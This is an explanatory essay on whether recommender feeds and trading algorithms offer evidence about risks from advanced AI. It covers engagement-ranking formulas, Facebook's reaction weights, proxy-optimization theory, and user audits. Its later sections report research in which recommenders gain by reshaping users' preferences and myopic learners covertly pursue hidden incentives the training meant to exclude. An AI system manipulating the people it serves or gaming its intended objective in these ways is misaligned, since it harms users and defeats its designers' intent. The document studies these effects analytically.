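# Recommender systems, trading algorithms and social media as evidence about advanced AI

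## The systems and the argument drawn from them

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. A trading algorithm is software that sets the details of orders to buy and sell shares, bonds and other securities. Both came into mass use in the 2000s, and both make far more decisions than any staff of editors or brokers could. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite them as early, real cases of a danger they expect from much more capable machines: a program pursues a measurable goal very effectively, with results that the people affected never asked for. The alleged harms include political polarization, damage to teenagers' mental health and sudden crashes in share prices.

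### Recommender systems

Most people encounter recommender systems through social media feeds. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, averaged 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). That count includes the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger, so presumably fewer people scroll a ranked feed on a given day. A year earlier, Meta (2025) told investors that its systems would make "trillions of recommendations" every day.

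Companies keep most of their recommender code private, but the general design is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blogs, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents, and found much the same sequence of steps across platforms.

Automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast search that needs little computation then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to candidates that might interest the user. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual number of candidates at about 500, while Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found about 1,700 per request in the code that X (formerly Twitter) released in 2025. Some of X's candidates come from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest, from accounts the user doesn't follow,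 by modeling the user's interests and past interactions.

A machine-learning model then estimates, for every candidate, the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it, linger on it and so on. Such measured activity is called engagement. In the notes to the code it published in May 2026, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, a few of which signal displeasure, such as blocking the author or reporting the post.

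The system then boils these predictions down to one number per post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(report) × P(report) + …

Reports and blocks carry negative weights, so a post that the user seems likely to report or block ranks lower. In X's 2023 formula, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5, according to Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). These weights can determine which of two posts ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, while the chances for a second post are 5% and 3%. The first scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.285 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.43, so the second ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply to 5.0. If the like stays at 0.5,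 the same two posts score 0.20 and 0.175, so the first ranks higher. Li and Gao describe predicting reactions as a forecasting task and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform".

A last pass reorders the list before it reaches the screen, for instance to stop one author or news story from filling the page, and mixes in advertisements. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone, since the formulas also include terms such as the likelihood that an item is low-quality news. But some of the corrections still serve long-term engagement. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives variety as an example, because a monotonous feed may hold attention better today but spoil the experience over time.

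Finally, engineers train the prediction models on records of what users did with earlier items, so users' clicks affect what the feed shows later. This makes the system a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input, so that a change can grow or die out. According to Brookings' 2022 policy brief *@elonmusk and @twitter*, the loop makes money because the more a person uses the platform, the better the system can fit the feed to that person, who then stays longer and sees more advertisements. Time spent rose 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads in the third quarter of 2025, and PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* attributes the growth to better recommendations.

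Outsiders can only partly check how these systems work. X has published more of its code than its rivals have, but Bekavac and Mayer still found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting that X left out of the release. The parts that decide what to filter and how to rank were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which examined source code directly, and that one dealt with news apps. Most claims about what a feed optimizes therefore rest on company accounts, leaks, or inference from what users see.

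### Trading programs

European Union law defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading is algorithmic whenever a computer determines any individual parameter of an order, even if a person also intervenes. Using a computer only to route orders to a trading venue or to process transactions afterwards does not count.

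A trading algorithm's basic cycle is shorter than a feed's. The program receives prices and orders from the exchange and uses a rule or a model to decide whether to send, change or cancel an order. The exchange matches the order or lets it wait, then sends new prices to every participant, and the cycle starts again. This feedback loop also runs through other firms' programs, because one program's sale becomes part of the data the others receive.

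Trading programs have quite different purposes. A pension fund selling a million shares would drive the price down if it offered them all at once, so it uses an execution program to sell them in smaller batches. *Optimal Signal Extraction from Order Flow* (2025) gives a common rule, Q = ηV, which has no term for price. Q is the number of shares the program sells, V is the volume trading in the market, and η is the fraction of that volume the program aims for. With η at 5%, the program sells 10,000 shares while the market trades 200,000.

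Market makers stand ready to both buy and sell, and earn the small difference between the two prices. A witness told the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that this work has moved from trading floors to computers inside the exchanges' own data centers. The firms typically earn a small fraction of a penny per share, so they rely on high volume, and when their data look faulty they stop trading until they know why. Much of this is high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. The term has no legal definition in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016).

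That looseness is one reason why figures for the reach of trading programs vary so much. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) puts algorithmic traders' share of US stock volume at 92% in 2019, and gives estimates for high-frequency firms that range from 26% to 61% between 2006 and 2018. Markets Media's *US equities trading revenues jumped in 2025* reports that algorithms and automatic order routers carry 43% of "buy-side" activity, which means trading by investment funds and similar clients. The 43% figure leaves out the firms that do the most automated trading, so it doesn't really conflict with the 92%. Basar (2026), in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes*, gives a more recent figure for traffic, reporting on November 30 that the New York Stock Exchange had processed more than a trillion messages in a single day on three occasions.

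It is harder to say how much of this is AI in the current sense. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, found that the share of AI content in patent applications for algorithmic trading rose from 19% in 2017 to over 50% in each year since 2020. Patents indicate what firms hope to build but are only a rough guide to what they run. Plenty of trading software uses no machine learning. The slicing rule above, for example, is one line of arithmetic.

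These systems also do a lot of good. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

### Proxies, misalignment and general agents

A platform cannot directly measure whether a user's evening on its app was worthwhile, so it measures clicks and minutes. This engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what someone wants. The fund's trading program also has a proxy objective, because it tracks a percentage of trading volume while the fund wants a good price for its shares.

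The term "misaligned", often applied to a system whose proxy leads to bad results, means that the system pursues an outcome different from what some party wants. It conveys little unless that party is named. The Brookings brief distinguishes direct alignment, which means that a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which means that its conduct benefits society. Twitter's recommender appeared directly aligned in 2022 because it was very effective at keeping users on the platform, but the brief faulted its social alignment. Users are another party, and what they want may differ from both the company's wishes and the public good.

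The term reinforcement learning also causes confusion. In this method, a system tries various behaviors, and those that raise a reward, such as the score in a video game, become more frequent, so that over time it collects as much reward as it can. Engineers instead train the standard prediction model in a feed to forecast clicks accurately, without rewarding it for causing them. Some platforms blur this distinction by letting an algorithm choose the weights in the scoring formula to raise a single overall measure, such as how many users come back.

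AI-risk writers worry most about general agents, which plan and act towards goals across many kinds of task. Early forms exist, such as Meta's personal agent, Muse, which according to Veiga had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October 2026. A feed ranker only orders posts, while an agent may write code, send messages and spend money. Reasoning from the ranker to the agent is an argument by analogy, with the ranker as the source (the known case) and the agent as the target (the unknown one).

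### Three claims

An article in Quanta Magazine in January 2020 put the popular version of the argument well. It opened with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a robot that is asked to make paper clips and turns the world into a paper clip factory. The article said that misaligned AI "has become an issue far sooner than expected", though readers might dismiss the story as academic. Its most alarming example was YouTube's recommender, which was designed to increase viewing time and seemed to do so by suggesting ever more extreme videos. The argument drew on a general thesis from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that nobody can write down and correctly weight everything people care about. In his view, a machine that optimizes a written goal will therefore end up misaligned with people, and the risk grows with the machine's intelligence.

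At least three claims run together here:

- (a) Optimizing systems already in use cause harm that nobody wanted.
- (b) They cause it by mechanisms that do not depend on how clever the system is.
- (c) More capable systems will do the same, and worse.

Each needs its own evidence. Evidence for (a) has to show what would have happened without the system. It could come from an experiment that gives some users a different ranking, or from order records that let investigators reconstruct a crash. Public anger and legal trouble are weaker evidence. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over teenagers' mental health, which shows that the accusation was serious and expensive but doesn't measure an effect. The words "nobody wanted" also need support, because if managers knew about a harm and kept the weights as they were, the system did roughly what its operator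 chose.

Claim (b) is about causes. Finding the same failure in a one-line trading rule and in a large neural network would support it, while evidence that the harm came mostly from business decisions or users' existing tastes would weaken it. Claim (c) is a prediction, and data on feeds can't establish it alone. Establishing it also requires either observations of more capable systems or a reason to think that added capability strengthens the mechanism instead of curbing it.

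A person can also accept one of these claims without accepting another. For example, someone might agree that feeds do harm but attribute all of it to advertising, while someone who thinks the evidence on feeds is thin might still fear general agents for reasons unrelated to social media.

Proponents of the argument use different cases. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), draws lessons from the US stock market crash of May 2010, in which prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), uses social media feeds and claims that their algorithms learn to change users. Writers on multi-agent risk, who study what can go wrong when many AI systems act on one another, also use markets, where programs from rival firms have interacted for years and left detailed records.

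Skeptics object to different steps in the argument. One group of scholars accepts that much of the harm is real but blames the companies, which choose the goals and keep the profits. These scholars see the algorithm as a tool, so they think (b) misidentifies the cause. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, questions how much we can learn about it from recommender systems.

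## Ranking by engagement, and whose interests it fails

Engagement became the standard proxy mainly because it is quick to measure. A company may want loyal users and steady advertising revenue, but it needs a more immediate measure to decide which post to put at the top of one person's feed this morning. It uses clicks and comments because it can record what the user does with every post on the screen. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains this in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and gives an early example of the problems this can cause. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait preview pictures, some sexualized, spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

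### Facebook's points

Facebook is the best-documented case because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal files to Congress in 2021. In January 2018 the company reorganized its News Feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Like X's formula, MSI is a weighted sum of predicted reactions. In Narayanan's reconstruction, Facebook also adjusted the sum for how close the user was to the person who posted.

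Facebook expressed the weights in points. In 2018 a like earned one point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with added text earned 30, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook later changed the points several times, and *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traced many of the changes through the same files.

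Suppose the program has to rank two posts from equally close friends, a holiday photo and an angry political post. The predictions below are invented and show the expected number of responses per 1,000 views.

| Response | Photo | Political post | Points, 2018 | Points, late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" reaction | 8 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| "Angry" reaction | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
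| Reshare with text | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Comment | 1 | 5 | 30 | 15 (assumed) |

With the 2018 points, the photo scores 30 + 40 + 30 + 30 = 130 and the political post scores 5 + 30 + 90 + 150 = 275. The political post ranks first, although users are six times as likely to like the photo. With the later points, the scores are 62.5 and 84.5, so the order stays the same even though an anger reaction now earns no points and a reshare earns very few. Comments supply 75 of the political post's 84.5 points.

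The 15 points for a comment are a guess, based on Merrill and Oremus's report that even a one-character comment counted as much as 15 likes until the 2020 changes. But the example fits Narayanan's suspicion that Facebook's 2020 fix, cutting the weight of reshares, also backfired. It left comments with by far the highest weight, and one reliable way to attract comments is to post something divisive. He says that nobody outside the company can know whether the fix backfired without more documents.

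Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had presented MSI as a sacrifice. He wrote that people would spend less time on Facebook, but would spend more of it with friends and family and find it more valuable. Internal memos gave a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The change worked by the company's own measures. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that time spent fell, as predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

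Part of the trouble came from people writing posts to suit the ranking formula. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One divisive BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from readers attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The weights in a ranking formula therefore affect which posts people write, as well as the order in which existing posts appear. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

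None of this evidence comes from an experiment. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but doesn't really address whether the ranking made them worse. The company's own data are stronger evidence. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news.

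Facebook counted an angry reaction as worth five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, then cut its value to zero in September 2020. Staff had proposed lower values in 2019, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. As another safeguard, Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful. This was enough to bury an ordinary post with a score of a few hundred, but the formula had no upper limit. A few posts scored up to a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

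When Facebook finally cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and according to a document that Merrill and Oremus cite, their activity did not change. That one weight had therefore been exposing users to more of this content with no benefit to Facebook.

### Why optimization drains what the proxy omits

Facebook might simply have picked bad numbers, or the problem might be more general. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when a machine pursuing an incomplete goal must eventually leave a person worse off than before it started.

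In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. A utility function U gives the overall value of a state of the world, s, and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Once that limit is reached, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives the machine a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the machine keeps raising the proxy until it is as high as the constraint allows.

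The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents the user's limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take a lot of work to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

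In an invented example, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, roughly as in a chronological feed. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and utility is 16. To raise revenue and quality in equal steps, the machine has to take resources from the other two. At first this increases utility, which reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5 and the squares still add up to 100. But the proxy is only at 10 and can go higher, so the machine continues until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy is then at its maximum of 14.1, and utility has fallen to the same value, below the 16 it started from.

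This happens because the proxy leaves some attributes out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at all, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy. That would increase the score, so the process would not yet have settled. The machine can therefore reduce well-being without being hostile to it, because the proxy omits well-being, which uses resources that could raise the score.

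The loss in the example is small because diversity and well-being stop at zero. The paper's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It states that the person's losses can become as large as you like, whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that two conditions hold:

- The set of states that are both affordable and at least as good as u is compact for every utility level u. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you end up somewhere either impossible or bad.
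- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. The tenth hour of video adds less to a person's life than the first, while the loss of sleep keeps growing. The theorem's converse also holds, so if the first condition fails, a machine can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without guaranteed ruin.

The model's trade-offs exist in a real feed, because attention is limited, but its other assumptions are shakier. The model's machine optimizes one fixed proxy forever, whereas Facebook's engineers kept changing theirs. It also pushes the proxy to its limit, and real rankers are nowhere near that, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, by Narayanan's figures. And a user whose well-being collapses may delete the app, which lowers engagement, so optimizing the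 proxy can protect an omitted attribute a little. This probably limits the harm one feed can do to one user, but it does less to limit harms to people who don't use the feed.

The theorem also covers only the end of the process. In the example, utility rose by a quarter before it fell, and only measurement can show whether today's feeds are still raising utility or have started to lower it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but somebody has to protect many attributes that nobody has managed to list. The other is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that point. This provably helps if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react. If it may destroy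 things for negligible gains, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

Facebook's changing weights look like a crude version of the second remedy. This remedy can be slow, as Facebook took three years to get from its first weight for the angry reaction to its last.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) reports a toy simulation whose results are less uniform than the theorem's. Users are players who either cooperate with their neighbors or cheat them, and who want a new neighbor only when the current one cheats. A recommender suggests the new neighbors, and engagement is the number of replacements. Suggesting cheats therefore raises engagement, because their victims soon come back for another suggestion. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement usually, but not always, left users as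 a group worse off than recommenders trained to promote cooperation.

### What users say they want

The most careful measurement of the gap between engagement and users' own judgment comes from Twitter (now X). In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown them. Participants read all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether it was political, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

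Comparing the two sets controls for whom people follow, which many earlier studies did not do. If someone follows angry accounts, both feeds will contain angry posts, so the difference between them comes from the ranking.

The effects below are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings vary within the chronological feed. By convention, researchers call 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

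| Outcome, ranked feed compared with chronological | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

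The last two rows matter most here. Overall, users slightly preferred what the algorithm picked. They disliked its choices only in politics, and there the difference was small, although the political tweets it chose were much angrier. So the audit supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Engagement ranking served these users slightly better overall than chronological order, but worse on politics, which many people consider important. Readers also reported more of every emotion with the ranked feed, including anger, although the researchers had predicted it would leave them happier and less angry.

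Milli and colleagues then used stated preference as the proxy, building each person a feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see among the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Giving users what they ask for may therefore serve them well but public debate badly, although a pool of about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, leaves little civil disagreement to choose from.

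The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Because the audit compares two feeds at one moment, it can't show how years of ranking affect the accounts people follow or the tweets they write. Testing whether such feeds cause lasting changes in political attitudes requires experiments that run for months.

A more recent study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), measured how strongly posts expressed 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model scored posts from participants' own X feeds on each value, from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). The researchers could then reorder a feed by whatever values a person chose.

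In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabeled versions of their feed side by side. One used X's order, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's top values first. Participants identified the reordered feed in 76% of trials, against 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to choose which values to raise or lower, and the success rate fell to 63%. These results show that the reordering works, but not that people liked the result better, because the researchers asked which feed matched the values, not which one participants preferred.

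The finding that attracted attention comes from a smaller group, the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders. The strongest values in their X feeds by far were hedonism, at 8.9 on an index that gives more weight to posts near the top, and stimulation, at 7.1. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.1 and those with a social focus 1.6. X's order and the order that each participant's sliders produced had an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are exact opposites.

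There are several reasons to doubt commentators' claim that this proves X's feed is misaligned with its users.

The study has no chronological baseline, so people may simply post a lot of hedonistic content on X. The language model was less accurate than human raters on only three values, including hedonism and stimulation, though the gap was small. A tau near zero means that X's order has little to do with the chosen values, while an order that worked against them would give a negative tau. The participants' own settings raised posts about other people's welfare the most, but they also raised the group of values that includes stimulation.

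*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users and related the values in each post to how far X's ranking amplified it. It attributes the feed's value misalignment to tensions within engagement itself.

### Do users choose these feeds?

An obvious reply is that nobody forces people to scroll. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender argued in an online discussion that people would certainly rather have recommendations from Netflix or YouTube than a random selection, so in that basic sense the systems are already aligned. The engineer said critics who want more should explain how to measure it, and added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so it has little reason to keep people watching things they will regret paying for.

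Facebook's internal files support part of this. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". Usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off. Yet the same employee thought ranking had made the experience worse in a way that usage figures don't measure. Because ranking hides posts from dull acquaintances, people can keep adding acquaintances without cluttering their feeds, and they share fewer personal things with a crowd they hardly know.

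But a feed can easily beat random selection and still waste an hour of someone's evening. In the same discussion, another participant reported trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended. Psychologists often describe such cases using two modes of thought, one fast and impulsive and the other slow and deliberate. Narayanan argues that platforms learn mostly from the fast mode, because impulsive signals such as lingering on a video are much more plentiful than ratings or survey answers.

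Still, what people say in surveys isn't necessarily their true preference either. Viewers may ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. The engineer asked what it would prove if Netflix followed their requests and more of them canceled, and that question has no clear answer. A sensible test would look at what people endorse later, but companies can do this only to a limited extent. They test most changes over short periods by giving a random group of users the new version and comparing how often each group opens the app. Facebook ran one such test on notifications for a year and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it.

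The reply also assumes that each person chooses independently. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested that assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using real money and more than 1,000 American college students. Users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to deactivate Instagram. Economists would usually infer that the apps are worth at least that much to them. But when other students at their university would have their accounts deactivated too, users were willing to pay for it, an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

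The answers show that many students used the apps because others did, and would have preferred that nobody did. They chose to use the apps, but that choice is a poor guide to whether the apps make them better off. This weakens the argument from choice. However, the experiment was about whole platforms, so it does not show that ranking is to blame. Students may want TikTok gone because of the time it takes or the fear of missing out, and might feel the same about a chronological version.

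### The company or the algorithm

A feed may serve its owner very well even if it serves its users badly. As Cameron and colleagues note, Meta has warned investors for years that its business could suffer significantly if users became less engaged. A ranker that keeps engagement up is doing what its owner wants, so calling it misaligned wrongly suggests that it is malfunctioning rather than carrying out a business decision.

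Facebook's files contain strong evidence for this view. In spring 2020 the company stopped boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics, where early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed going further. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook also trained a model to recognize posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and according to Narayanan the company deployed a weaker one. In both cases people saw the harm, weighed it against engagement and made a choice. The states that sued Meta likewise targeted the company's conduct.

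But Facebook didn't choose all of the effects, and nobody there set out to make Polish politics nastier. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over how their rankings affect society, because they try to steer an enormous system with a handful of weights. They also tend to assume that the algorithm ranks content better than they could, and hesitate to decide for themselves which kinds should do well. The company chooses to work on that assumption and could drop it.

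People who build rankings mostly don't think greed explains everything. If it did, companies would ignore better measurements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including experts from seven large platforms. It concludes that signals other than engagement could improve results for both platforms and society, and that the obstacles are largely technical, such as scarce or poor data. Industry experts have reasons to prefer a technical diagnosis, but the example of the angry reaction supports it, since activity on Facebook didn't fall when the company stopped counting that reaction in its ranking.

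The files document two different failures. With the reshare boost, Facebook knew about a harm and kept most of the boost because it cared more about engagement. With the angry reaction, the proxy also worked against the company's own interests, and caution inside the company delayed a fix that turned out to involve no trade-off. Only the second is misalignment in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. In their model, a machine acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or a company, and their example assumes that the principal cares about community well-being but can't measure it. If the principal doesn't care, well-being isn't part of its utility function, and a machine that reduces well-being is working correctly.

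People who worry about advanced AI can reasonably reply to those who blame the company that companies will set the aims of advanced AI too. Those companies will face the same pressure to grow, and will probably also be able to measure only part of what matters. On this view, the problem remains even if Facebook is to blame. An agent that followed its operator's wishes perfectly would have kept the reshare boost in 2020, and would have been better at getting people to reshare.

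That answer supports the fear of obedient machines with careless or selfish owners much more than the fear of machines that resist their owners. Facebook took three years to decide that angry reactions should count for nothing in its ranking, but an engineer could then change the number without any resistance from the system.

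## Whether a recommender gains by changing its users

The ranking formulas described so far take a user's tastes as given and look for posts to match. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that a system built to maximize clicks can also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and so get more clicks by showing items the user is almost certain to click. Russell expects such a system to push users towards political extremes, because people with extreme views tend to click more predictably. He writes that social media algorithms learn to do this, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

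A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system shows. One can easily show on paper that a recommender can gain by causing such a shift, but it is much harder to establish whether any real feed has learned to do so. The political damage is a separate question that needs experiments on real feeds.

### A taste that grows

Suppose a feed shows one item at a time, chosen from two. The user clicks item A with probability 0.5, however often it appears. Item B starts at 0.4, but the user comes to like it more with each showing, which raises the probability of a click by 0.05, up to 0.9.

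| Steps | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 15.25 |

A myopic policy picks whatever gets the most clicks now and ignores effects on later steps. It shows A every time, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, so the user never sees B and never develops a taste for it. A long-horizon policy counts later clicks as well. It shows B from the start to build the user's taste for it, which loses 0.15 clicks over the first two steps but gains far more later.

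Engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A click t steps from now counts as γ^t of a click now, so a γ of 0 gives a myopic policy. If the example runs indefinitely, B is the better choice when γ exceeds about 0.67. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) use 0.9 for streamed music in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. At that value, always showing B in the example is worth 6.9 clicks, compared with 5 for always showing A.

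A gain from changing the user isn't in itself a harm, since the arithmetic is the same whether B is a conspiracy channel or a string quartet. A myopic policy can also give the user the same new taste by accident, without any planning. Most recommenders occasionally try out items they wouldn't otherwise show. After three such trials, B's value is 0.55, and from then on the myopic policy shows B because it yields more.

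### Narrowing without planning

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest formal studies of that accidental route, modeled a user whose interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it. It found that if the item keeps appearing, interest drifts without limit, towards obsession or aversion, under mild conditions. Roughly, it is enough that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further.

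They then simulated 5,000 rounds of recommendations, five items at a time, with several ways of choosing the items. Tastes drifted fastest under the long-horizon policy, which was given data on which items the user would warm to most quickly and showed those. It also collected the most clicks over time. The second-fastest drift came from a program that was given the user's exact current interests and always showed the top five, without accounting for future effects. Two standard learning methods, which balance known favorites against trials of other items, produced slower drift. Random selection was slowest, though tastes still drifted. With every method except random selection, the same five items soon filled both the recommendations and the top of the user's interests.

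Planning speeds up the drift, but accurate prediction is enough to start it. Trying out random items usually slows the drift, though it can speed it up by uncovering the items that will hook the user most. The more reliable remedy was a steady supply of new items, so that the system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones.

All of this depends on how the simulated user works, and that user never gets bored or talks to anyone else. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only slow or speed up a process that depends on the user's own psychology.

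### Hidden incentives

Keeping systems myopic could stop them from pursuing the gains from changing users, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this safeguard is harder to maintain than it looks. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behavior would raise the score, and revealed if the training method can find that behavior. A system pursues the incentive if it ends up behaving that way. In the example above, an incentive to cultivate B is present when clicks are counted over twenty steps, but a myopic training method does not reveal it.

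Krueger and colleagues ran their test as a small game in which a program either cooperates or defects on each turn. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current turn's score and adds a full point to the next turn's. They trained the programs to maximize only the current turn's score, so a program that works as intended should defect. Programs with ordinary training almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic and the scoring hadn't changed, but many learners now cooperated, because a learner that cooperated last turn scores better this turn and the outer loop copies it. Larger populations made cooperation more likely. Even without an outer loop, one common learning method cooperated persistently in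 three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so it credited the current move with the reward that the previous move had produced.

They found a similar pattern in a toy news site, where users grew more interested in whatever topic the site put on top and used the site less when the top article didn't interest them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and it changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, and below that level, those trained this way changed users less than ordinary ones did. This is a small piece of evidence that more capable learners are better at finding incentives to change their users, though the researchers designed the site's users to be changeable.

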